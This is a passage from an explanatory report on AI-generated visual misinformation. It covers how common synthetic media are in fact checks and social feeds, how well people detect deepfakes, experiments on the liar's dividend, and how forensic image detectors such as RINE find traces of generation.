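E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

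Likes count double so that the passive and active sides have equal weight. A post that is one standard deviation above average on all three measures scores 0. One that is one standard deviation above average on likes but average on reposts and replies scores −2.

Miscaptioned posts had the highest median scores and AI-generated posts had lower ones, for both images and video. People seem to like an AI picture and scroll on, whereas a miscaptioned picture more often starts an argument. This may be because miscaptioned pictures more often concern a real dispute, or because many AI pictures are just nice or funny to look at. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. It measures only the balance of reactions, so a very popular AI post can have a low score and still get thousands of replies.

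The total that defines a viral post counts likes and reposts equally, and likes are usually much more numerous. AI posts could therefore reach the top 1% mainly through likes, so the value of 1.56 doesn't show that users repost AI images 56% more often.

A second problem with the comparison is that it includes only posts that received a note. Users may not bother to correct an obviously artificial picture until it becomes popular. In that case, the AI posts in CONVEX would be more popular than AI posts in general, and V would be too high. AI posts get their first note somewhat later, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

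### Shares of fact-checkers' work

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes monthly totals for a network of fact-checking organisations. In *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025), EDMO reported that 210 of the 1,722 articles contributed by 32 organisations, or 12%, dealt with AI-generated content. In December 2025 the share was 16% (252 of 1,605 articles), which EDMO (2026) called another record. The share later fell, but it was back up to 15% (210 of 1,361) in June 2026, according to EDMO.

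The organisations published the same number of articles about AI in June 2026 as in October 2025, but AI's share rose by three percentage points because they published fewer articles about everything else. EDMO thinks the increase from May to June was probably due to a craze for AI-generated "fan cams", often sexualised, during the men's football World Cup. A rising percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people are faking news events.

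Monthly shares can also vary widely. ImageWhisperer, a project by Henk van Ess, takes fact checks from a Google database and has an AI model sort them. Its *What 392 Fact-Checks Tell Us About This Fortnight's Misinformation* (2026) found that 105 of 392 claims, or 27%, involved AI. The largest category was fabricated text with no media manipulation. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) put the AI share at 34% of 867 claims in April 2026, and ImageWhisperer reported 25% of 379 claims in May. The world's misinformation is unlikely to have changed so much in a month. The number of claims fell by more than half, so the mix of fact-checking organisations or topics may well have changed too.

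AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks in Britain, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). This figure and those from EDMO and ImageWhisperer include claims with no picture or video, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares on X. If about 80% of fact-checked claims still depend on media, as in the older English-language survey, EDMO's 15% would correspond to roughly 19% of media-based claims, and Full Fact's figure to about 30%. These estimates assume that nearly all the AI content is visual or audio, which is not quite true.

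### How much of it could do harm?

A simple count of synthetic items gives a fake video of a cat the same weight as a fake video of a riot. Full Fact, working with the University of Westminster, tried to distinguish such cases in *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. They examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times in total. The sample included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots.

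The researchers judged 94 of the items substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Under a model of harm from a four-year research project, 46 items (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, or had already done so. The other 66 (58.9%) had little or no such potential. The possible harms ranged from financial scams and bad medical advice to vigilante violence. Most would affect a large part of society, for example by changing political attitudes, and only one concerned a particular individual.

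The researchers assessed potential, or what an item could lead to, and a false claim that might contribute to unrest does not necessarily do so. An item with little potential on its own can still add to a general distrust of what people see online. The study describes the 112 items as a snapshot, so multiplying the two Full Fact figures would not show that one in ten of the organisation's fact checks concerns harmful AI content.

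### What appeared in election feeds

All of these counts include only posts that a user or fact-checker objected to. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, avoided this by examining feeds directly. They set up dummy accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X during the 2024 elections in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and added Truth Social in the US. On each platform in each country, one account followed prominent people and organisations on the right and another followed those on the left. Research assistants checked the feeds daily for about six weeks per election in most of the countries, and longer in the US, and saved any visual misinformation they found.

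Anstead and Cammaerts found 402 items, of which 49% were AI-generated, ranging from 38% in Belgium to 60% in the US. These shares are far higher than those on X, even though the study is older than most of the CONVEX data. The difference is largely one of definition. They counted memes and jokes, and 39% of their items were satirical or humorous. One was a deepfake of the British politician Nigel Farage playing the video game Minecraft, which few people would write a corrective note about.

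The researchers rated 60% of the items as not credible, meaning that even an inattentive user was unlikely to mistake them for accurate visual information, and 25% as credible. The US was the exception, with 38% not credible and 37% credible. AI-generated items there were also rated credible far more often than the rest (69.1% against 16.3%). These American figures aren't quite consistent. If 60% of the items were AI-generated, the two rates would make about 48% of all American items credible, not 37%. The AI-generated items may still have been more credible, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the difference.

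Official party and candidate accounts posted nearly 70% of the items in France and 45% in Belgium, but only 20% in the UK and 9% in the US. Activists, supporters and anonymous accounts were more important in the UK and US. The right-wing feeds accounted for 74% of the collection.

This method also has limitations. The dummy accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, so the platforms' algorithms had less activity to respond to than they would with a real user. Truth Social locked the researchers out after a few days. The assistants could save only what they recognised as misleading, so they may have missed convincing fakes. Anstead and Cammaerts say their data show trends but are not statistically representative.

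### How selection changes the numbers

| Source | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Images on X with a note about them, 2021–2026 | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Videos on X with a note about them, 2021–2026 | 12.8% |
| EDMO | All fact checks by a European network, June 2026 | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | Fact-checked claims worldwide, May 2026 | 25% |
| Full Fact | All of its fact checks, October 2026 | Nearly a quarter |
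| Anstead and Cammaerts | Visual misinformation in political feeds, 2024 | 49% |

None of these percentages measures the share of synthetic media in all circulating visual misinformation. The first five rows include only posts that someone noticed and decided were worth correcting. If people notice synthetic posts more or less readily than other misleading posts, the share in these rows will be too high or too low, even if every post is labeled correctly.

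The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose that synthetic posts have a chance *a* of entering the count and other misleading posts have a chance *b*. Then:

measured odds = true odds × a/b

The measured share of AI images among misleading images on X is 16.3%, which gives odds of 0.163/0.837, or about 0.19. If users are twice as likely to write a note on an AI image as on another misleading image, the true odds are half as large and the true share is about 9%. If they are half as likely, the true share is about 28%. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and neither of these seems extreme to me.

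The counts probably exaggerate the problem. Synthetic media are new and make good stories, and the Hype Index shows that fact-checkers have given them extra attention before. AI fakes may also be easier to correct, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that raters agree on notes about them more often. The counts also include many trivial items. Most of the material in Full Fact's harm study had little potential to hurt anyone, and most of what appeared in the election feeds would not have fooled anyone. Anstead and Cammaerts conclude that deepfakes may have played less of a role in the 2024 elections than commentators had feared. They cite Donald Trump's claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, which he made himself in a televised debate, as the most prominent falsehood in the American campaign.

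The counts are also probably too low. The most convincing fakes go unreported. Dufour and colleagues noticed several images that looked AI-generated, but their raters had to leave them out of the AI category because the fact checks didn't mention it. This error may be growing, because the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested missed more of the newer AI images than of the older ones, and people may be having the same trouble. CONVEX also leaves out posts that X or their authors have removed, and Dufour and colleagues expect more harmful posts to disappear faster. A cloned voice in a private message won't appear in the counts unless a recipient sends it to a fact-checker.

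Some synthetic media reach a large audience without making any claim that would interest a fact-checker. Dufour and colleagues point out that one of Facebook's 20 most widely viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023 contained an AI-generated image. They also cite a survey of more than a hundred Facebook pages that post such images, which found that many commenters seemed unaware the images were synthetic.

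The two readings could both be true. The first is mostly about how much damage synthetic media do, and the second about how many there are. There could be far more synthetic misinformation than anyone has counted, even if most of it has little effect. Anstead and Cammaerts would dispute the claim about effect. They argue that an image can be dangerous without being believable, because racist or authoritarian pictures can help extremists find each other and can strengthen false narratives.

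I'm more confident that AI-generated visual misinformation has increased than I am about how common it is. AI-generated media were rare in fact checks before 2023 but now appear in them regularly, and they have also become more numerous on X. Some of this increase could come from people suspecting AI more readily, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, because the tools have become much easier to use. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists the five most widespread false stories in Europe in September 2026, and two of them included AI content. One was about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and the other showed Ukrainians whom the army was supposedly forcing to the front.

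A better estimate would require a random sample of what users see, weighted by views, with every item checked whether or not anyone had complained about it. Outside researchers can't easily draw such a sample. As Anstead and Cammaerts note, many platforms have closed the interfaces researchers once used to download posts in bulk, or have made them prohibitively expensive.

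## What viewers believe, and how real footage comes to be doubted

The number of fakes in circulation is a poor measure of how many people believe them. Viewers can mistake a synthetic file for a recording, or dismiss a recording as synthetic. Reducing one mistake can increase the other, since someone who distrusts all footage will never fall for a fake but will also dismiss every real recording.

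### Ability and lean

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to recognise fakes from a general tendency to answer "fake" or "real". In a typical experiment, participants label a mixture of synthetic and authentic items. Let H be a participant's true positive rate and F the false positive rate, with the same meanings as for a detector. Two numbers then describe the participant:

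d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures a person's ability to tell real from fake, with 0 meaning no ability. The second, c, measures their lean toward one answer, and is positive for people who tend to answer "real" and negative for those who tend to answer "fake".

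Suppose that one viewer labels 60% of fakes and 40% of real recordings as fake, while another labels 90% of fakes and 78% of real recordings as fake. Both are about equally good at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 0.5. The second viewer misses far fewer fakes only because they label most recordings as fake, a bias reflected in a c of about −1. An experiment that showed only fakes would give this viewer a score of 90%, which would greatly overstate their ability to tell fakes from real recordings.

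### How well people recognise fakes

Research up to 2024 suggested that people are poor at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), titled *As good as chance* in an earlier version, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)* gives the review's pooled accuracy as 57% for video, 62% for audio and 53% for images, where guessing would score 50%.

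Newer results for images vary widely, largely because the researchers chose different images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 images chosen for their difficulty, and 165 users averaged 54% accuracy. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants averaged 85% on portraits, including ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Two-thirds of those portraits were AI-generated, so if the trials had the same mix, always answering "AI" would have scored 67%, but 85% is still far from chance. Neither collection resembles the fakes that spread on social media, which aren't chosen for difficulty.

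The best recent evidence on video comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and half were real footage of similar subjects. Average accuracy was 62.5%, with a d′ of 0.66.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar 60% among 87 people who judged 36 clips. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 had made from text alone. They recognised 49% of "outpainted" clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. Each technique had only six clips and used a different model, so the model may matter as much as the technique.

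Listeners find it hard to tell cloned voices from real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 people's voices with ElevenLabs software, using about four minutes of speech from each person. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was 0.10, which was not reliably different from the chance level of zero. Another 50 listeners did much better with AI voices that didn't imitate a particular person (d′ = 1.30).

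A convincing deepfake also has to sound like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same speaker about 80% of the time.

The table shows how often people recognised each kind of item in four studies. One of them, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), tested people on images of everyday life and of more unusual scenes. In each test, half of the items were synthetic, so someone who favoured neither answer would say "AI" about half the time.

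| Material | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | "AI" as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (*Bridging the Gap*) | 58% | 80% | 39% |
| Unusual images (*Bridging the Gap*) | 40% | 79% | 30% |
| Video (Xue and colleagues) | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Voice clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 62% | 40% |

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that participants had a general bias towards assuming clips were synthetic. Their averages don't support this, since participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. The bias does appear for real footage of nature, which participants recognised as real in only 48% of cases.

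People seem to be growing more suspicious of real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants identified real recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake. An experiment by Lavan and colleagues suggests one reason is that more convincing fakes make people doubt real recordings. Listeners labelled 81% of 40 real voices as human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were more convincing clones.

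Participants in all of these experiments were told to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for them, and may do worse. But a social media post also comes with a caption, an account name and replies, which can expose a fake that looks perfect.

### Confidence in spotting fakes

Before the test, Xue and colleagues asked participants how many clips they would get right. The average prediction was 62%, almost exactly the average result, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

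On average, participants also placed themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults, about 13 points above their actual position in the sample. People who rated their own AI literacy highly performed better than others but overestimated themselves by more.

Participants who were too certain of individual judgments were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. These are correlations, and asking about a clip's origin just before asking about sharing may have strengthened them. If the pattern holds on social media, people who share synthetic clips as real footage will often be sure the clips are real.

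### When an AI image makes a false claim more believable

Viewers can fail to recognise a fake image and still not believe the claim that comes with it. Guo, Zhong and Hu measured belief in the claim itself in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in November 2025. They took 20 photograph-like images from a Reddit community for Midjourney pictures and wrote a false headline to fit each one. They also used 20 true headlines with real photographs. The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, because the researchers wanted to avoid strong prior opinions about politics or health.

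The 212 American participants first saw each image alone and rated how realistic and surprising it was. Then they saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it. In a separate round, they rated their belief in each headline. All the scales ran from 0 to 10.

Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each additional point an image scored on realism, and 0.29 points higher for each additional point on evidence strength. Belief was therefore nearly two points higher for an image that scored three points higher on both. Belief did not vary with surprise.

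These are also correlations, because the researchers used participants' own ratings and didn't assign realism at random. Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so the headline can't have influenced that rating. They rated the strength of the evidence afterwards, and some may have rated an image as strong evidence because they already found the headline plausible.

The participants then read a line stating whether each headline was true or false. Average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13. The drop probably overstates how well corrections work, since the instructions told people to base their new ratings on what they had just read. The image's realism and evidence strength did not reliably affect belief after the correction, or memory of the correction a week later.

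Guo and colleagues conclude that platforms and fact-checkers should look first at realistic images that strongly support the accompanying text. Such triage could help because, in the study's statistical model, the same one-line correction reduces belief in a false headline much more when the participant believed it strongly. Belief that started at 7 would fall to about 2.6, while belief that started at 2 would fall only to about 1.8.

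The rule leaves out how many people see a post and how much damage it could do, so it isn't enough on its own to set priorities. It also isn't specific to AI. A real photograph with a false caption looks realistic and can seem like excellent evidence, so it would often rank near the top. Guo and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### The same claim with different media

A good way to measure what AI adds would be to show separate groups the same false claim with a synthetic image, with a real image out of context, and as text alone. Few experiments come close to this, and the two closest each leave out one of these three conditions.

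Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview about Christian values with an accurate caption. The other groups saw a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, above one of three videos:

- the same interview, unaltered
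- a cheapfake, with her words from other interviews cut into it
- a deepfake, in which an impressionist's voice and altered lip movements made her state the preference openly

Participants found the deepfake the least credible, about a point below the accurately captioned interview on a seven-point scale, but it still affected them. Agreement that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees was 3.47 with the accurate caption, 3.87 with the out-of-context video, 4.25 with the cheapfake and 4.01 with the deepfake. Only the cheapfake and the deepfake differed reliably from the accurate version, and only the deepfake lowered opinions of her integrity. The out-of-context video didn't differ reliably from either fake, so the study doesn't establish that AI is more misleading than a false caption. The study also had no text-only group.

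*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) compared fake videos with text-only fakes in an experiment with 2,085 people. Videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or a cheapfake, so the video format seems to have mattered more than the use of AI.

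Results from other experiments are mixed. Weikmann and colleagues cite several in which deepfakes of politicians were no more credible than false text. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one in which people judged video deepfakes more accurate than cheapfakes and were more likely to share them, the reverse of the Austrian result on credibility. Differences in deepfake quality may explain some of this disagreement. The Austrian deepfake was made with a phone app in 2023, and *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible and audible deepfake flaws make a message less credible.

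*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for candidates even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact checks didn't repair all of the damage, which is compatible with Dan's finding that journalists' fact checks could reduce it.

### The liar's dividend as an argument

Dismissing real evidence as fake is older than deepfakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, give the example of Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that deepfakes would make such denials more effective, and called the benefit the liar's dividend. Their argument can be set out in steps:

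1. People know that convincing fakes exist.
2. They can't easily tell whether a particular recording is one.
3. When the person in a real recording calls it fake, some viewers therefore become less sure that it is real.
4. Viewers who doubt the evidence punish the person less.
5. Lying therefore pays better than silence or an apology.

The detection studies support the second step, and awareness of deepfakes is growing. In the surveys by Schiff and colleagues, the share of Americans who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, although the two samples came from different survey companies. The later steps are harder to establish, because viewers may believe the footage rather than a politician's excuse.

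A politician can also blame the recording on political enemies, giving loyal supporters a reason to stay loyal whatever they privately think of the evidence. Schiff and colleagues call this "oppositional rallying", and they call casting doubt on the recording "informational uncertainty".

A denial in court can be useful even if it persuades no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander who claims the audio of an unlawful order was cloned may delay the proceedings and force an expensive dispute between experts.

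### Testing the liar's dividend

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician claimed that the report was false or the video was a deepfake. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

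Across the pooled experiments, falsely denying a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the denial appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

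Appealing to uncertainty had no reliable effect in either of the two experiments that used video. Blaming opponents had no reliable effect in the first, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the second, which was run just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes or stronger partisanship might explain the change. Most of the liar's dividend therefore came from disputing written reports, although the original worry was about recordings.

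The third step of the argument, that viewers come to doubt the evidence, has mixed support. The first four experiments found no clear fall in belief, possibly because the survey question was ambiguous. In the fifth, which used only text, participants were asked whether the politician had really made the remark. In the comparison group, 44% believed the politician had, compared with about 36% of those who had read a denial.

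Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works about as well, fakes may add little to what liars could always do. In another part of the project, a fact check could eliminate the gain from claiming misinformation.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024. They showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think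 the video was manipulated.

Schiff and colleagues mostly failed to find what looks like the same effect for video, but they made a different comparison. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the ratings without the lie raising them. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the video without a response from the politician. In their analysis, doubts about the video account for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, or about a sixth. The study gives good evidence that a politician who lies about a video can do better than one who apologises, but weaker evidence that the lie works by discrediting the video.

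The two sets of experiments also used different scandals. About half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to respondents, which may have made them harder to deny. The German respondents had no stake in a Texas or Connecticut politician, and slurred speech is easy to imitate by slowing a clip down. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims that a video is fake might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. This is plausible because video generators have improved so much since 2022, but a small study with an apology as its baseline can't confirm it.

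Neither team found that a single false claim reduced general trust in the media. In the American experiments, only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall.

### Real images that people called fake

In October 2023, a Community Note on X wrongly labeled a graphic image from the war between Israel and Hamas as AI-generated. The note later disappeared, as Poynter (2023) reported. The people who wrote and rated such notes were trying to correct misinformation, so a real image can be discredited even when no one intends to deceive. Detectors can also discredit real photographs by flagging them as AI-generated. At the time, fact-checkers were mostly dealing with real footage from other wars and countries, so people were suspecting AI more often than it was being used.

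A case from September 2025 fits the theory more closely. A video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. A White House official confirmed that the footage was real by telling journalists that a contractor had been doing maintenance. President Trump nevertheless told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, and joked about blaming AI if something really bad happened. Little was at stake, and his own staff had already contradicted his claim. The claim would have been much harder to disprove if the only witnesses had been people with a reason to stay silent.

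False suspicion can also hurt the person in the recording. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke an unsuccessful military coup.

### Do warnings help?

A general warning that any video might be fake gives viewers a reason to doubt every video but doesn't help them decide which ones to doubt. In signal detection terms, it should shift their bias toward judging videos fake without changing their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell fake videos from real ones.

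Some experiments fit this prediction. Schiff and colleagues cite two survey experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow in which informing voters about deepfakes made them distrust real political videos. Grohmann and colleagues cite research by Toni van der Meer and others in which warnings about misinformation made accurate news seem less credible too.

Specific instruction has done better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five interventions on 1,200 people. The interventions improved participants' ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in the real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with US government analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns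 in 50 AI-generated and seven real images, and the analysts became better at judging a varied set of both kinds. Earlier training had helped people recognise fakes but not real images.

Practice alone may also help. In *Bridging the Gap*, seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56% and on real images from 78% to 82%. Greater suspicion alone should have lowered accuracy on the real images.

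The gains aren't reliable, however. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found mixed results from attempts to improve detection. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments designed to improve it. For voices, the survey of AI-generated speech cites an experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly. Xue and colleagues cite research in which telling people how they had performed lowered their confidence without making them more accurate.

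Asking people to look more closely at images might be a simpler alternative to training. Guo and colleagues had another 150 people rate their belief in the same headlines without rating the images first. They believed the false headlines slightly more than the group that had rated the images (4.41 compared with 4.14), and the true ones about as much. Judging the images may therefore have reduced belief in false claims without creating general distrust. However, the difference is only about a quarter of a point on an eleven-point scale, and the two groups were recruited separately.

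Training in how to spot particular flaws can also go out of date. The analysts learned from images available in 2024, and newer generators make fewer of the old mistakes. Someone who has learned to look for a malformed hand may take a well-drawn one as a sign that a picture is real.

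## How detectors look for traces of generation

Nearly all current detectors are trained on large collections of synthetic and authentic media. They can examine any file, whereas a watermark reader works only if the generator's developer built in a watermark.

### From image to verdict

Suppose a fact-checker has a 12-megapixel picture of a burning tower. MAFDNet, a small detector from *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), would process it in four steps.

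1. Preprocessing puts every image into the same form. The software saves the picture as a JPEG, removes its metadata and cuts a square of 256 × 256 pixels from the centre. In this case the square contains about half a percent of the picture.
2. Feature extraction suppresses the scene and brings out fine detail. One filter subtracts from each pixel the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Another shrinks the square to half its size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original. Further filters bring out noise, edges and differences between the colours. A neural network summarises the results, while a separate branch measures the strength of coarse and fine patterns across the square.
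3. The last layers combine these measurements into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above 0.5, the verdict is "synthetic".

Many other detectors first shrink the whole picture. *No Pixel Left Behind* notes that shrinking can obscure subtle traces, but cropping discards everything outside the crop. For example, MAFDNet's central square would leave out flames added near the edge of the picture.

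During training, the software compares each score with the correct answer using a formula called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the score, and *y* is 1 for a synthetic image and 0 for an authentic one. For a synthetic image, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average loss. Using any difference that separates the two groups of examples can lower the loss, even if that difference is unrelated to generation.

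The choice of threshold matters too. Suppose that two synthetic pictures score 0.80 and 0.40, and an authentic photograph scores 0.60.

| Threshold | Synthetic (0.80) | Authentic (0.60) | Synthetic (0.40) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | One missed fake |
| **0.5** | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | One missed fake, one false alarm |
| **0.3** | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | One false alarm |

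No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the photograph scores higher than one of the fakes. A newsroom that is afraid of dismissing a real photograph might choose 0.7, while a platform that sends flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer 0.3. Strict thresholds can miss many fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report that a video detector from their own company, BitMind, caught only 24% of the fakes in a collection of circulating videos when allowed to flag 1% of the authentic ones.

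### The main kinds of trace

An image can be written mathematically as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves carry the overall light and shade, and fine ones carry texture and noise. The strengths of these waves make up the image's frequency spectrum, where some generators leave traces that are invisible in the picture.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in stages. If a stage doubles the width and height by putting zeros between the existing values, the new frequency spectrum consists of four identical copies of the old one. Later filters weaken the extra copies but may not remove them. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes what is left as spikes or checkerboard structures in the spectrum. The spikes differ between generators because the filters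 do. Parts of the spectrum still resemble each other after filtering, so *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-Similarity in the Spectrum* (2025) compares those parts with one another.

Many newer generators are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. According to *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), all of a model's pictures share the decoder's fingerprint because they all pass through it. Part of this fingerprint is a shortage of the random noise that a camera's sensor leaves in photographs. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that compression and decoding remove much of this noise, which weakens the high frequencies. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated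 Image Detection* (2026) instead reports a rise in AI-generated images at the very highest frequencies. Both findings can be true if the rise is confined to the extreme end of the spectrum.

Sensor noise also includes a faint pattern that is the same in every photograph from a camera, because each point on the sensor responds slightly differently to light. Investigators call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. They can check whether a disputed picture carries a camera's pattern only if they have other photographs from that camera. Other tools don't need photographs from the same camera. Noiseprint learns patterns typical of a camera model, and LOTA, which *FiSeR* (2026) describes, examines the lowest binary digits of each pixel's value, where noise is easier to separate from the scene.

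Face swaps can leave a seam where the new face meets the original picture, visible as a slight change in sharpness, colour or noise. Researchers can train a detector to find these seams without deepfakes, using images blended from altered copies of real photographs. This helps the detector recognise swaps made with unfamiliar software, but a face that a model generated together with its background has no seam.

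Another approach starts with a large vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million images paired with text. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and train a small classifier on its output. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with encoders not trained to detect fakes. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.885 on AI-generated video, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. On deepfaked faces it reached 0.80, compared with 0.83.

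Pagon and colleagues conclude that success on these tests may depend mostly on a general understanding of images and video. The results could also mean that general encoders preserve forensic traces. On faces, the encoder's sixth layer gave the best result, while the eleventh did no better than chance. Early layers usually represent fine detail, so this pattern fits the forensic-trace explanation somewhat better.

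Reconstruction methods use a generator to test whether an image is synthetic. DIRE, a detector from 2023, runs an image through a diffusion model and measures how much the output differs from the input. The model can approximately reproduce a diffusion-generated image but not a real one, according to *GenShield* (2026). *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that such methods can depend on the model used for reconstruction. DIRE averaged only 54% accuracy on newer generators and social media images in tests reported in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024).

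### RINE, B-Free and SPAI

Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors on images from X. RINE changed which parts of an encoder a detector uses, B-Free changed the training data, and SPAI changed what the encoder learns.

Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) introduced the detector RINE in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*. The version of CLIP they used processes an image in 24 successive blocks. Earlier detectors used only the output of the last block, which mostly describes what the picture shows. Traces of generation are fine details, which earlier blocks preserve better, so RINE collects a summary from every block and learns how much weight to give each one. It also crops images instead of shrinking them. The training loss combines cross-entropy with a term that pulls images with the same label closer together in the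 network's internal representation. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so training takes about eight minutes.

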